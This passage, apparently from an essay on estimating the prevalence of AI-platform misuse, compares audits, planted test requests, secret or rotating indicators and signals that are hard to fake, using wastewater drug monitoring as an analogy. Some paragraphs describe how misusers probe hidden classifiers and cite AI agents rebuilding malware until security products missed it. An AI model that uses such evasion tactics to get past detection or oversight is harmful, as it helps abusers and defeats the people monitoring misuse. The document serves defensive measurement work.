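The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of requests from time to time, whatever the proxy shows. If the share of misuse were 1%, an audit of 20,000 requests would find about 200 cases and estimate the share to within about 0.14 percentage points. It would also clearly show that misusers had moved away from new accounts, since about 36 of the 200 cases would come from them, down from about 120 before the change.

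A company with a good audit may need a proxy only for the weeks between audits. The proxy carries over the audit's error and adds error from any drift since then. Misusers may also adapt the day after the audit. An audit can only count misuse that a labeller can recognise, so it would miss much of the distillation.

The AI labeller can change too. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends testing it on a gold set, which is a set of items with trusted labels, every time its provider updates the model. For very rare violations, the paper suggests combining daily samples into weekly ones. Combining seven equal samples narrows the confidence interval by a factor of about 2.6, but it makes a sudden change in the middle of the week harder to see.

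A company can also have staff send realistic harmful requests and check how many its systems catch. If the systems catch 600 of 1,000, the company might estimate their sensitivity as 60%. Sending the same requests every month would also show whether the systems had become better or worse at catching them.

But staff can plant only the misuse they can imagine. If real misusers have learned to avoid detection, the systems might catch only 18% of their requests, or 18,000 out of 100,000. Dividing 18,000 by the 60% catch rate from the planted cases gives an estimate of 30,000, less than a third of the true number. The test of Chainalysis's labels had a similar limitation, since coverage of one illegal service was a poor guide to coverage of another. A company could base its planted cases on misuse that audits have recently found, but these would still leave out whatever the audits had missed.

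### Secret and changing indicators

If misusers don't know which pattern the company is counting, they can't avoid it deliberately. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people will still try to manipulate a classifier they can't see. They can learn from its decisions, for example by opening ten accounts that behave differently and seeing which ones survive.

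AI can automate this kind of learning. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The same approach could work against any secret rule that leads to a visible ban, although this group was evading security products rather than a measure of misuse. It wouldn't work against an indicator that the company only counts, because the misusers would get no response to learn from.

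Outsiders can't check an estimate if its inputs are secret, as with Google's hidden list of flu searches. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) examines a compromise in which the decision-maker reveals part of the rule. In some cases, this can help people who deserve to pass without telling the others enough to cheat. For example, an AI company might say that it looks at account history, so that honest customers keep one account, but not say which features of that history it counts. That would reduce mistaken bans, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the estimate.

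Changing the indicator regularly makes copying harder, because misusers have to imitate ordinary users in many ways at once. But the company has to estimate b and m for every new indicator, and small errors in them look like changes in misuse. If it switches to a new indicator and underestimates b by 0.1 points, the estimate of misuse rises by about 0.18 points that week. Running the old and new indicators together for a few months would reveal the difference, unless misusers had already adapted to the old one.

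A company could also keep one indicator solely for measurement. If the indicator it uses for bans shows misuse falling from 1% to 0.25%, while the reserved one stays at 1%, the misusers have probably adapted. But the company can't use the reserved indicator for enforcement, so some people may suffer harm that it could have prevented. The reserved indicator may also fail if it is related to the one used for bans. For example, a scammer who buys an older account to avoid a ban also acquires its history, its verified phone number and perhaps its payment record.

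### Signals that are costly to fake

Drug researchers can estimate cocaine use from a residue in sewage that users can hardly avoid leaving. The body turns cocaine into benzoylecgonine, which passes through urine into the sewers. Laboratories measure its concentration in untreated wastewater, multiply by the day's flow of sewage and divide by the number of people the treatment plant serves. They then estimate consumption by correcting for how much of the drug the body excretes in this form. *Wastewater analysis and drugs* (2026), from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), covers 115 cities and reports that the amount of this residue rose by 22% between 2024 and 2025.

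Someone could distort the figures by pouring drugs down the drain, but chemists can detect this for some drugs whose molecules come in two mirror-image forms. The body changes the ratio between the two forms, so the ratio in the sewage can show whether the drug has passed through a person.

The method has limits that would matter for AI too. It measures the quantity of a drug, not the number of people who take it, so the 22% rise could mean more users, larger doses or purer cocaine. Estimates of the population behind each sample also vary widely, which makes the indicator's denominator uncertain. Researchers sampled most of the cities during only one week in spring.

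On an AI platform, the best equivalent would be something that misusers can't reduce without also reducing the misuse. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes causal features, which affect the outcome, from spurious ones, which only correlate with it. Account age is spurious, because a scammer with an older account can run the same scam. The number of conversations with victims is closer to a causal feature, because a scammer who halves it will probably defraud fewer people. For distillation, the corresponding feature is the total number of answers on useful subjects, which stays the same however many accounts share the work.

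Even these signals can come from legitimate use. A customer service company holds thousands of conversations, and programmers ask for millions of coding answers, so b is well above zero and can drift. Volume is also a poor signal of hacking, because hackers need few requests, and distillers may come to need fewer than they do now.

Wastewater also has the advantage of containing residue from every user in the city, whichever dealer sold the drugs, while an AI company can measure only what passes through its own service. The nearest equivalent would be to count the harm that misuse causes, for example through fraud reports to banks or abuse images found online. Such counts would include misuse of open-weight models, but they couldn't give any one platform's share.

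Scam reports from banks could help to detect displacement. Suppose banks receive reports of 1,000 AI-assisted scams a month, and a provider can trace 400 of them to its own service. After it tightens its safeguards, it can trace only 200. If the banks' total falls to 800, the 200 scams it no longer traces have probably stopped. If the total stays at 1,000, the scammers have probably moved to another service or become harder to trace. The comparison only works if victims keep reporting scams at the same rate and banks can tell when a scammer has used AI, which is becoming difficult.
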